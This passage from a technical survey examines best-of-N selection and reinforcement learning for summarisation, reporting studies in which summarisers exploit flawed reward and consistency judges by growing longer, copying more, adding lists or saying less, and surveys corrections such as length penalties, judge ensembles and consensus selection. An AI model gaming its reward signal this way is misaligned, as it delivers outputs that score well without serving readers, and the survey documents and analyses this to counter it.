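If T5-XXL had selected the winners, they would have beaten an ordinary summary 98.5% of the time, since the best of 64 outranks one more random draw with probability 64/65. Under the linear model, a win rate of 85.3% implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the XL judge and T5-XXL, compared with 0.76 between two XL judges. About 40% of the XL judge's gain would therefore not show up in T5-XXL's scores, compared with 24% for a second XL judge's scores. For the base judge, the implied correlation with T5-XXL is about 0.3.

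A judge that is 5.6 points more accurate on pairs picks summaries whose win rate is almost 17 points higher, because selecting among 64 candidates applies the judge's advantage many times. However, T5-XXL learned from the same comparisons, so its judgments may share some errors with those of the selecting judge.

### The same judges under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on KL divergence from the base summariser, so a small $\lambda$ allows stronger optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same summariser, judges and T5-XXL evaluator for both methods, so the results are directly comparable. These are the evaluator's average scores with a single reward model as judge.

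| Judge | Best of 64 | RL, λ = 0.5 | RL, λ = 0.3 | RL, λ = 0.1 | RL, λ = 0.03 | RL, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.24 | −0.97 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Large | 0.28 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| XL | 0.59 | −0.74 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |

With the base judge, best-of-64 does better than reinforcement learning at any setting. Reinforcement learning over-optimises against this judge, scoring far lower under the hardest optimisation than under the mildest. At the smallest penalty, its score has barely begun to decline with the large judge and has not declined with the XL judge. Best-of-64 avoids the collapse with the base judge but misses much of the improvement, as measured by the evaluator, that reinforcement learning achieves with the stronger judges.

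Some of that improvement is doubtful. The researchers also used PaLM-2-Large, a prompted model that had not seen the TL;DR comparisons, to compare summaries in both orders. Under reinforcement learning, its judgements showed more over-optimisation than T5-XXL's, with win rates that fell as the summariser moved further from its starting point. T5-XXL had probably rewarded some of the same faults as the judges used in training.

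Length and copying are likely examples. When the researchers trained the summariser with the smallest penalty and the average score of five large reward models as the judge, its summaries doubled in length. An earlier version of *Helping or Herding?* reports that the longest span copied from the post grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters. Each of the five reward models produced similar drift when used alone. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so training turned a weak preference into a large change.

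These figures are for reinforcement learning, and we shouldn't expect the same from best-of-N. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write summaries it would almost never have produced before, but best-of-64 can only return one of the base summariser's 64 attempts. The winners therefore can't be twice as long as usual unless candidates of that length already turn up fairly often.

Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a separate reinforcement-learning experiment with their earlier 1.3B reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries with higher scores were worse. Samples from a model with a divergence of 250 nats were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

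The KL divergence at a turning point on such a curve may not convert reliably into a number of candidates. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average score, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the base summariser. The final 1.3B model trained with reinforcement learning had a divergence of 18 nats, which the best-of-N formula would equate with choosing from about 180 million candidates. People liked its summaries, so the same divergence need not mean the same degree of over-optimisation for both methods.

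### Experiments with a known true quality

Asking people to judge winners at every value of N is expensive, and other reward models may share the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues avoided both problems in 2022 by letting a large reward model stand in for the truth. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers could then look up the gold score of any winner. Their tasks were general instructions, not summaries. They fitted the gold score under best-of-N with

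$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly the gains wear off. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If that were 2, for example, the divergence at the peak would be 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. Under reinforcement learning they needed a different formula, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$, which is another reason not to carry a turning point from one method to the other.

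Two later papers included best-of-N summarisation in wider comparisons. Ramé and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the parameters of several reward models to make a single judge, and tested it on TL;DR with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. In their best-known result, summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning with the averaged judge won 79.4% of comparisons against those from a model trained with a single reward model. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised training, best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but did not focus on the effect of adding candidates. They found that reinforcement learning coped better than supervised training with unfamiliar inputs but produced much less varied text.

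In the controlled TL;DR experiment in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 summaries of one post. Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model's scores as a stand-in for the summaries' true quality. They then put errors into the judge by hand, giving the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the summaries false scores that fell as true quality rose.

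One experiment used pools of up to 1,000 candidates and measured how often the winner was at least 10% better than a random summary. As the pools grew, this rate rose and then fell, while the judge's score for the winner kept rising. Even when the judge's scores were false only for the top 5% of summaries, a softer selection rule gave results about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates onwards. This threshold is unsurprising, because a pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing a summary from the top 5%, compared with an even chance for a pool of 14.

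The experiment shows that errors confined to the top scores are enough to make the winning summaries worse as the number of candidates grows. It can't be used to estimate how common such errors are or when a real judge's winners will start to get worse, because the researchers chose the errors, which determined where the decline began. It also used only one post, so it doesn't show how results vary between documents.

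In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used proxy judges whose errors arose from training. They used Gao and colleagues' design with 800 general prompts and 12,600 responses to each. The judges had only 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, more markedly with noisy labels or fewer comparisons. In others it declined from the start, and in a few it dipped or stayed flat before rising at large N. Natural errors can therefore produce several of the patterns the theory allows. But because the judges were so small and were tested on general instructions, the experiment is weak evidence of how often each pattern would occur in summarisation.

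### Recent studies of larger pools

The two TL;DR experiments plotted human preference and other judges' scores against N. Direct measurements of the selected summaries' length and faithfulness at several values of N are harder to find, and the closest recent studies don't select by a judge's score alone.

In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) varied the pool from 1 to 64 candidates on CNN/DailyMail. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects a summary by consensus. An automatic metric checks each candidate against all the candidates in the pool, and the method selects the one with the highest average agreement. The idea is that an invented detail is unlikely to appear in many independent attempts.

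Similarity to the reference summary peaked at 8 candidates and then declined gradually, while measures of factuality generally kept improving up to 64, though on XSum they fell after 32. The best number of candidates was therefore much lower for similarity than for faithfulness. References in CNN/DailyMail often omit key points, so the decline in similarity there may not mean that the summaries got worse.

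The experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary best-of-N for two reasons. First, the researchers rescaled each metric by its lowest and highest values before averaging, so the curves show the direction of change but not its size. Second, under consensus, each new candidate also helps judge the others, so a larger pool makes the selection rule itself more reliable, whereas a reward model makes the same errors however many summaries it scores.

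Length could still affect which summary is selected. Soetedjo and colleagues found a slight positive correlation between summary length and the metric behind the consensus score. Under the linear model, the selected summaries would therefore tend to get slightly longer as the number of candidates grew.

They also compared the selected summary with the best one available among 16 sampled candidates per article. Ordinary summaries averaged 39.96 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the reference, and the best of their selection rules reached 40.67. Picking the candidate that scored highest against the reference would have given 51.85, so selection captured only about 6% of the possible gain. That upper limit is somewhat artificial, because it rewards candidates that happen to use the reference's words. Even so, at this pool size, a better selection method could have improved the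 results far more than extra candidates.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) covers headlines, paper titles, abstracts and other texts written in a particular user's style, with ROUGE against the user's own text as a proxy for true quality. Under a perfect judge, the expected quality of the chosen text grew with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the pool added about the same amount. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the sixth doubling added less than a third as much as the first.

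Larger pools can also help when the selector assembles a summary from parts. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) builds each summary from sentences selected from several drafts. The drafts come from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. On CNN/DailyMail, raising the number of beams from 4 to 12 increased the score on MiniCheck, a factuality metric, from 76.0 to 87.6 for summaries based on Llama-3-8B. For BART, an older summariser, the score rose from 95.0 to 97.7. But on two other factuality metrics, the Llama summaries scored highest with the smallest pool, so it is unclear whether the larger pool made them more faithful.

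## Selecting for factual consistency

A factual-consistency judge scores a summary only for its faithfulness to the source. Selecting by that score should reduce unsupported claims in the chosen summaries, but a summary can also score highly by saying very little.

### How a consistency judge works

Most consistency judges rely on an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Developers train it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To judge a summary, the model estimates whether text from the summary follows from text in the source. A neutral verdict counts against the summary because the source doesn't support the statement, even though it doesn't contradict it.

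Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to rerank summaries this way. For a document $D$ and a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, their score is

$$\text{support}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} P(d \text{ entails } s_j)$$

The judge compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and keeps the highest probability of support, since one supporting sentence is enough. It then averages these probabilities across the summary's sentences.

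Averaging sentence scores can hide a false sentence. Suppose four sentences of a summary score 0.98 and the fifth, which is made up, scores 0.05. The average is 0.79, slightly higher than that of a summary whose five sentences all score 0.78. Checking each summary sentence against one source sentence at a time and keeping the highest score can underrate a good summary sentence, which often combines facts from several places in the source. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) addresses this by ranking the source sentences by how well each supports the summary sentence, then adding them one at a time, starting with the best, to the text that the summary sentence is checked against.

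Newer judges split the summary into claims before checking it. For example, "The firm, founded in 2009, cut 400 jobs" contains two claims, and a single score for the sentence can't show which is wrong. FENICE and FIZZ, the two judges that Soetedjo and colleagues used, both have a language model rewrite the summary as short factual statements and then test each one for entailment. FENICE typically extracts three to six claims from a summary and FIZZ extracts many more, so the same fabricated detail can make up a quarter of FENICE's claims but only a small fraction of FIZZ's.

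### Early results with entailment models

Falke and colleagues had crowd workers check 100 news summaries from each of three systems, and found errors in 8%, 26% and 25%. They then tested whether entailment models could choose better summaries, using 107 articles that each had five candidates, with at least one correct and at least one incorrect. The summariser's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. Using the best entailment model, based on BERT, lowered this to 28.0%, but two of the five models did worse than the summariser's own ranking.

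They also tested reranking with all 100 candidates per article, using a weaker model called ESIM because BERT was not yet available to them. With five candidates, ESIM had lowered the error rate slightly, from 42.1% to 39.3%. With 100, the share of selected summaries that were incorrect rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. That difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign of the improvement they had hoped for.

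One of their examples shows what went wrong. The source reports that a house built for a former Australian prime minister opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary said that the house "was built for inspection", and all five models gave this at least a 96% chance of being entailed. Nearly all the summary's words come from the source, and entailment models at the time often relied on word overlap.

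Accuracy on standard entailment tests also predicted accuracy in selection poorly. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) tracked a standard model through training and found no correlation between the two. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that a model could rank pairs of sentences reasonably well yet fail to rank whole summaries against long sources. Training on longer source texts helped. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) instead generated questions from the summary and compared the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. This method outperformed the entailment models on 373 sentence pairs that Falke and colleagues released.

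### Why the score can favour saying less

Even a judge that assesses every individual claim correctly can favour short summaries. Suppose each claim a summariser makes has a 0.97 probability of being supported by the source, independently of the others. A two-claim summary is then fully supported $0.97^2 \approx 94\%$ of the time, but an eight-claim summary only $0.97^8 \approx 78\%$ of the time.

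Averaging over claims removes only part of this advantage. The expected average is 0.97 for both lengths, and Soetedjo and colleagues found little or no correlation between the number of claims in a summary and its score. But best-of-N selects the highest score, and short summaries reach a perfect score more often. Suppose half the candidates contain two claims, half contain eight, and the judge breaks ties at random. Whenever the pool contains a perfect score, the winner is a two-claim summary 55% of the time. If each claim has only a 0.80 chance of support, that rises to 79%.

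Vagueness helps for a similar reason. The claim that a firm cut some jobs is true if it cut 400, but also if it cut only 40. Removing a detail can therefore make a claim more likely to be supported, but can't make it less likely.

To correct for this, the judge also needs to measure coverage. One way is to list the source's key points before looking at any candidate, then count how many each summary conveys.

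| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 | 8 |
| Supported claims | 2 | 7 |
| Support | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Key points conveyed | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Coverage | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean of support and coverage | 0.33 | 0.78 |

A judge that scores only support picks A. The harmonic mean of support $p$ and coverage $c$ is

$$F = \frac{2pc}{p + c}$$

which is low whenever either is low, so A's perfect support can't make up for its missing content. By this measure B wins easily.

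Some readers should still prefer A. If each key point adds one unit of value and each unsupported claim subtracts $k$ units, A is worth 2 and B is worth $7 - k$, so A is better when $k > 5$. This could be true for a doctor reading about drug doses, or for anyone who will act on the summary without opening the source. But B's error may be minor, such as a wrong weekday, so the harm depends on which claims are false as well as how many.

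With several candidates, a reader who can't accept any false claims may not have to settle for A. If each claim has an 87.5% chance of being supported, as in B, about a third of eight-claim summaries contain no unsupported claims. At least one of four such candidates would then be fully supported 81% of the time, though the true chance is probably lower because a model that misreads a passage once is likely to misread it again. The selection rule could choose the fully supported candidate with the best coverage.

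### What happened under reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser on XSum by reinforcement learning, with entailment models as the judges. The summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. Numbers are easy to get wrong, so leaving them out makes a summary less likely to contradict the source.

Using an ensemble, which combines the scores of several judges, improved results only slightly over using a single judge, and it made little difference whether the judges had separate pretraining. All five judges in the ensemble rewarded the same change when used alone. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that because the judges score only factuality, they all reward the same simple strategy of writing short summaries with little content. Combining judges can cancel out errors that differ between them, but these judges were mostly correct in scoring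 the short summaries as faithful, and none of them measured coverage.

Studies of reinforcement learning for question answering found similar problems. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models often learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) shows that counting claims does not solve the problem. Researchers rewarded a model for both the share and the number of its claims that were correct, and both measures rose. But its answers beat the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons, because it had added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the reward for the number of correct claims with one for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A measure of coverage should therefore count the key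 points from the source that a summary includes, not simply the number of claims it makes.

The opposite mistake is to reward only coverage. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that models exploited a reward that only counted the required points in an answer. The remedy was a second objective that required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct.

### Whether reranking has the same effect

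Eisenstein and colleagues ran best-of-N on TL;DR and chat replies but not on XSum, so we can't tell from their experiment whether selection with the same entailment judges would also shorten summaries. As with length on TL;DR, any shortening should be smaller than under reinforcement learning. Under the linear model, if the score correlated at −0.2 with length, the winners from 16 candidates would be about 0.35 standard deviations shorter than average.

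Some consistency metrics score short summaries much higher than longer ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) compared summaries of about 50, 100 and 150 tokens. SummaC, a metric based on entailment, scored the 50-token summaries highest by far, while a language model judging overall quality rated the 150-token summaries highest. If candidates varied this much in length, the two judges would tend to pick from opposite ends of the range. The shorter summaries may have contained fewer errors, so these scores do not establish that SummaC is biased.

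Soetedjo and colleagues provide the closest test of selection by consistency alone. They used FENICE to choose among 16 sampled candidates per article and scored the winners with FIZZ. The FIZZ score rose from 39.4 for ordinary summaries to 55.8 on CNN/DailyMail, and from 16.9 to 28.8 on XSum. Word overlap with the reference summaries also rose slightly on both datasets, which suggests that the winners had not lost much of their content. But FIZZ works on the same principle as FENICE, so the two may share errors. Soetedjo and colleagues also report average lengths only for each summariser, not for the winners.

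When the XSum candidates came from beam search instead, ROUGE-1 overlap with the reference fell from 41.8 to 38.0. The drop more likely came from discarding the summariser's own first choice, which on this dataset was already close to the reference, than from the loss of content that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Selecting by agreement among candidates, with no consistency judge, also discarded the first choice and lowered a related overlap score just as much.

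Human ratings of summaries of 50 news articles were mixed. The selection score gave a quarter of its weight to a consistency judge and the rest to agreement among candidates. With FENICE as the judge, the selected summaries scored 4.87 for factuality and 4.30 for informativeness on a five-point scale, compared with 4.79 and 4.19 for summaries chosen without reranking. Those selected with FIZZ scored 4.77 and 3.99, so they were less informative and no more factual than summaries chosen without reranking. The differences are small for a sample of this size, but they suggest that the loss of content may depend on the consistency judge.

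### Scoring faithfulness and coverage together

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, provide the best evidence from human evaluation that selection can improve coverage without making summaries less faithful. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left-leaning and right-leaning articles on a political topic, and it wrote nine candidate one-sentence summaries of one side's view. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored each candidate from 1 to 5 for coverage and for faithfulness, and the researchers used these scores to choose one.

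Different judges scored the selected summaries. Coverage, which a Mistral model scored from 1 to 5, rose from 3.10 for a single summary to 3.67 for the selected ones. AlignScore, a separate consistency metric that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.604 to 0.647.

Four politics students also marked the key points in the sources and summaries, which gave 75 annotated summaries per method. In the table, coverage is the share of the source's key points that the summary included, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's key points that came from the source. The last row is for a summariser that Ri and colleagues trained to prefer its own higher-scoring candidates.

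| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Points included | Points missed | Points invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single summary | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.338 | 3.059 | 0.765 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.544 | 2.882 | 0.735 |
| Trained on ranked candidates | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.721 | 2.500 | 0.618 |

Best-of-nine selection hardly changed the number of invented points. Faithfulness rose mostly because the summaries included more real points, which made the invented ones a smaller share of the total. For a reader harmed by each false claim, the benefit is therefore smaller than the faithfulness score suggests. The sample is also small. The gain of about 0.2 included points is only 1.4 times its standard error if the annotations are treated as independent.

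The selected summaries were about 9% shorter than single summaries but covered more key points, so selection had not simply rewarded length or made the summaries vague. This is probably because they were scored on coverage as well as faithfulness. Coverage had more influence than the researchers' two prompts suggest, because the faithfulness prompt also penalised omissions by reserving its top mark for summaries that included all the main arguments.

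Ri and colleagues had tested their judges beforehand on 370 article-summary pairs with known scores, built by mixing real key points with reversed or opposing ones. Qwen's faithfulness marks correlated at 0.62 with true faithfulness but at 0.70 with true coverage. The selection rule therefore in effect counted coverage nearly twice, which may explain why coverage improved but invented content did not decrease.

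AlignScore appears to judge faithfulness better than Qwen. In the same test, when two summaries of one article differed in faithfulness, AlignScore ranked them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for Qwen's marks. Some of Qwen's errors may have been ties, since it could give only five different marks. SummaC's scores had essentially no correlation with true faithfulness in this test, which makes its strong preference for short summaries harder to trust.

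Using the extra computation in other ways worked less well. Ri and colleagues had the summariser criticise and revise its own work for up to 18 rounds, and had up to nine copies of the model debate a summary. More rounds and more debaters improved coverage but not faithfulness.

### Ranking by shared content

*SCURank* measures content without using the source. Researchers had nine language models each summarise the same article, and GPT-4o-mini split the summaries into content units, which are short statements of a single fact. A clustering program grouped units with the same meaning. A unit's score is the number of units in its group, so a fact stated once in each of five summaries adds 5 to each summary's total. The summary's final score is this total divided by the square root of its length in tokens.

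For example, a 36-token summary with units worth 5, 5 and 4 scores $14/6 \approx 2.33$. A 64-token summary that adds two details found in no other candidate scores $16/8 = 2$. The rule therefore penalises rare details, whether they are inventions or facts that only one model included. It also rewards shared errors, since an error made by five models counts as much as a fact that five models got right. This risk is greater in ordinary best-of-N, where all the candidates come from one model.

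Dividing the score by the square root of length is a compromise between no penalty and dividing by the full length. On CNN/DailyMail, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.37 with no penalty, 0.13 with the square root and −0.14 with the full length. On XSum, the corresponding correlations were 0.21, −0.03 and −0.23. The same penalty can thus nearly remove the correlation with length on one dataset and leave some of it on another.

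*SCURank*'s method is also much less sensitive to the order of the candidates. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the nine summaries directly in a fixed order, agreement across five runs was 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement. With the order shuffled, agreement fell to 0.03, compared with 0.85 for *SCURank*'s method.

The human evidence is indirect, because the researchers used the rankings to train a smaller summariser and had people judge that model's output. On 30 articles from each dataset, annotators rated its summaries significantly more complete than those of a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's direct rankings. The annotators also rated its summaries more faithful, even though the ranking did not involve checking the source. Agreement between nine models may have filtered out some fabricated details, but the experiment did not test whether the top-ranked candidates were themselves more faithful.

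### Whether consistency judges reward copying

A consistency judge may favour summaries that copy sentences from the source, because a copied sentence is almost certain to be entailed by it. A faithful paraphrase scores well only if the judge recognises that the two wordings mean the same thing. The preference for copying is partly justified, because copying prevents errors. In Falke and colleagues' comparison, the system with only 8% incorrect summaries also rephrased the least.

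A summary can take all its words from the source and still join them into a false statement, as with the house built "for inspection", so favouring the source's words does not ensure accurate copying. Splitting summaries into claims may reduce the advantage of copied wording, because the language model rewrites both copied and paraphrased sentences before the entailment check.

In practice, reranking has sometimes reduced copying. The summaries Ri and colleagues selected shared shorter passages with their sources than single summaries did, averaging 1.4 words instead of 1.8 on a standard measure. *SummaReranker* (2022) trained a model to rerank news summaries by several quality measures. It also selected summaries that copied less, and people preferred them to the summariser's usual output. Both methods rewarded more than consistency, so neither shows what a judge that scored only entailment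 would choose. The paired edits used to audit reward models can test whether a particular judge prefers copied text.

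## Correcting the selection rule

A developer who knows a judge's faults can keep the judge and change how they use its scores to pick the winner. Corrections range from counting words, which takes almost no computation, to having a language model write a new summary from the candidates. Researchers have tested combined judges, consensus and merging on summaries. Most of the evidence for the other corrections comes from chat replies and reasoning problems.

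### Length limits and penalties

The simplest way to counter length bias is to subtract a fixed amount for every word. If $|y|$ is the number of words in summary $y$, the corrected score is

$$r_\lambda(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty per word. In this invented example, five candidates summarise an article with ten key points. Candidate E has the same content as C, plus 20 words of padding.

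| Candidate | Words | Key points | Judge's score (no penalty) | Score with λ = 0.05 | Score with λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | **−0.75** |
| B | 25 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.55 | −0.95 |
| C | 40 | 7 | 4.8 | **2.80** | −1.20 |
| D | 50 | 6 | 4.9 | 2.40 | −2.60 |
| E | 60 | 7 | **5.7** | 2.70 | −3.30 |

With no penalty, the padded summary wins. With a penalty of 0.05 per word, C wins, which conveys the same content in 40 words. At 0.15, A wins, although it leaves out eight of the ten key points.

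The padding test from the judge's audit suggests a value for $\lambda$. Adding 20 words of padding raises the score by 0.9, or 0.045 per word, so any penalty above 0.045 puts C ahead of E. C ranks first until the penalty reaches 0.132, when A overtakes it. B never ranks first, so a small increase in the penalty can reduce the selected summary's coverage from seven key points to two. The rule also assumes that the judge overrates every extra word equally. If padding raises scores more on some documents than on others, a single $\lambda$ will be too small for some and too large for others.

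A hard word limit needs no estimate of the bias. In the example, C wins with a limit of 45 words, but D wins with a limit of 50, although it is longer than C and conveys less. D also wins if only candidates of 35 to 55 words are eligible. A limit or a band therefore caps the extra length, but the judge still favours longer summaries among those that qualify.

Length limits also shrink the pool. If 40% of a summariser's outputs fall within them, a pool of 16 leaves about six candidates, and a pool of four leaves no candidates 13% of the time. Asking for the right length in the summariser's prompt wastes fewer candidates.

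Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, propose a length rule that works in the opposite direction. Their sentence-length regularised best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest value of

$$r(x, y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens and $\beta$ sets the strength. The amount subtracted shrinks as the text grows, so the rule favours long outputs. At $\beta = 20$, the value their tuning chose most often, a 24-token summary would lose 0.83 points and a 48-token summary only 0.42. They designed the rule to counter a bias towards short text in another correction, which penalises improbable outputs. Language models give short outputs higher probability, and in their data length and probability had correlations between −0.85 and −0.92.

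Ichihara and colleagues tested the rule on three chat datasets. They chose among 128 replies per prompt with each of five reward models and used a sixth to evaluate the winners. The rule's choices beat those of ordinary best-of-N between 49.9% and 54.8% of the time, counting ties as half. The two largest gains came on prompts about harmlessness, with judges whose scores correlated at only 0.09 and 0.14 with the evaluator's. For one of those judges, a random reply beat the top choice 52.7% of the time. If a judge already overrates long summaries, this rule would make the problem worse. Changing the minus sign to a plus would favour short summaries, but they did not test that version.

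An earlier paper, ODIN (2024), tried to remove length bias from the judge itself. It trained a reward model with two outputs, one meant to absorb the association with length and the other to measure quality independently of length. It then discarded the length output and used the quality output for reinforcement learning on chat tasks. Because extra length can add real coverage, this approach needs the same audit as a length penalty.

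### Combining several judges

Eisenstein and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of judges: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two are the most cautious, because they lower the score when the judges disagree.

Suppose five judges score one summary 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, and all give another a 4. Selecting by mean chooses the first summary, 4.2 against 4.0. Selecting by median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation chooses the second, because it scores 4 on all three measures while the first scores 3, 3 and 1.8. Which choice is right depends on whether the fifth judge noticed something the others missed or made a mistake.

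The scores must be on comparable scales. If one judge's scores vary ten times as much as the others', they will largely determine which summary has the highest mean. Adding a constant to all of one judge's scores for a document doesn't change which summary has the highest mean, but it can change which has the highest median or minimum. With judges from different developers, it is sensible to standardise each judge's scores within the pool before combining them.

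In the TL;DR experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles from five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and others from models that also differed in pretraining. The table gives the percentage of best-of-64 winners that the larger T5-XXL reward model scored above an ordinary summary.

| Judge | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
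| Five with shared pretraining, mean | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Five with separate pretraining, mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Five with separate pretraining, median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Five with separate pretraining, minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Five with separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 |

Separate pretraining matters more than the rule for combining scores. With XL judges, it adds 2.7 points to the mean ensemble, while the four rules differ by at most 1.7 points. The cautious rules have a slight advantage only with the smallest judges. The XL ensembles with separate pretraining also had a significantly higher win rate at 64 candidates when evaluated by PaLM-2, which, unlike T5-XXL, was not trained on the same comparisons as the judges.

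A single larger judge may work as well as an ensemble of similar total size. Five large models with separate pretraining have 3.9 billion parameters in total and reach 85.0%, almost exactly the result of one XL model with 3 billion. Pretraining five models also takes a lot of compute, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released theirs. WARM's averaged judge scores each candidate only once, but the models averaged to make it all shared pretraining.

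### Why shared errors survive averaging

Averaging removes errors only if they differ between judges. Suppose judge $k$ gives summary $y$ the score

$$s_k(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e_k(y)$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for length, and $e_k$ is judge $k$'s own error. If the three parts are independent, the average score of $K$ judges has variance

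$$\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the last term. For example, if all three variances are 1 and the scores are normally distributed, the winner of 64 candidates has a true quality 1.35 standard deviations above average with one judge, 1.58 with five, and 1.66 with unlimited judges.

The shared error in the winner grows by the same amounts, from 1.35 to 1.58 and then towards 1.66. Averaging reduces the judges' individual noise, so both quality and the shared error have more influence on which summary wins. If the shared error is a preference for padding, the ensemble's winners will be better than a single judge's but also more padded. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help, because an error that is identical in every score doesn't change the standard deviation.

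Eisenstein and colleagues observed shared errors under reinforcement learning, which optimises the judges' scores harder than best-of-N does. Lists appeared in about 8% of the chat replies that people preferred and in about the same share of those they rejected. After training with the ensemble as judge, about half of the model's replies contained lists. Training with each of three ensemble members alone had the same result. On TL;DR, summaries still became longer and more heavily copied when the ensemble was the judge.

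Their explanation is that an ensemble's disagreement is informative near the boundary between good and bad examples in the training data. On unusual text, all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can then be mistaken for certainty. Judges trained on different human labels, or used to score different qualities, are likely to share fewer errors than judges that differ only in their random seeds.

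### Preferring typical candidates

Minimum Bayes risk selection chooses the candidate most similar, on average, to the rest of the pool. A candidate's agreement score is

$$a(y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y_i, y_j)$$

where $U$ measures the similarity of two texts. This requires no reward model, but it also ignores everything a reward model knows about quality. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, therefore add the two scores together and choose the candidate with the highest

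$$r(x, y_i) + \beta\, a(y_i)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the rule is ordinary best-of-N, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches selection by agreement alone. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. This takes little compute, since each candidate needs only one embedding. The rule assumes that the judge is more likely to be wrong about unusual outputs than about typical ones.

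A more obvious way to keep the winner typical is to penalise outputs that are improbable under the base model, as reinforcement learning does with KL divergence. Jinnai and colleagues point out that this measure treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as different outputs. It was also highly unstable, ranging from 627 to 5,870 across 128 replies to one prompt about Broadway actors. When Ichihara and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind, it did not beat ordinary best-of-N in any of 15 combinations of judge and dataset, even at the weakest setting they tried.

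Ichihara and colleagues also tested the agreement rule in the same 15 combinations. Its choices beat those of ordinary best-of-N between 49.0% and 62.2% of the time. The rule helped most with the same poor judge that did worse than random choice on harmlessness. It gave no advantage with the most accurate judge, whose scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.75 with the evaluator's, winning 49.9% of the time on all three datasets.

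Its strength also needs tuning. Jinnai and colleagues tried many values of $\beta$ on 1,000 development prompts and scored the responses each value selected with a more accurate reward model. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 20 across three judges and three chat datasets. To tune $\beta$ the same way, a developer of a summariser would need readers or a trusted evaluator to judge the selected summaries.

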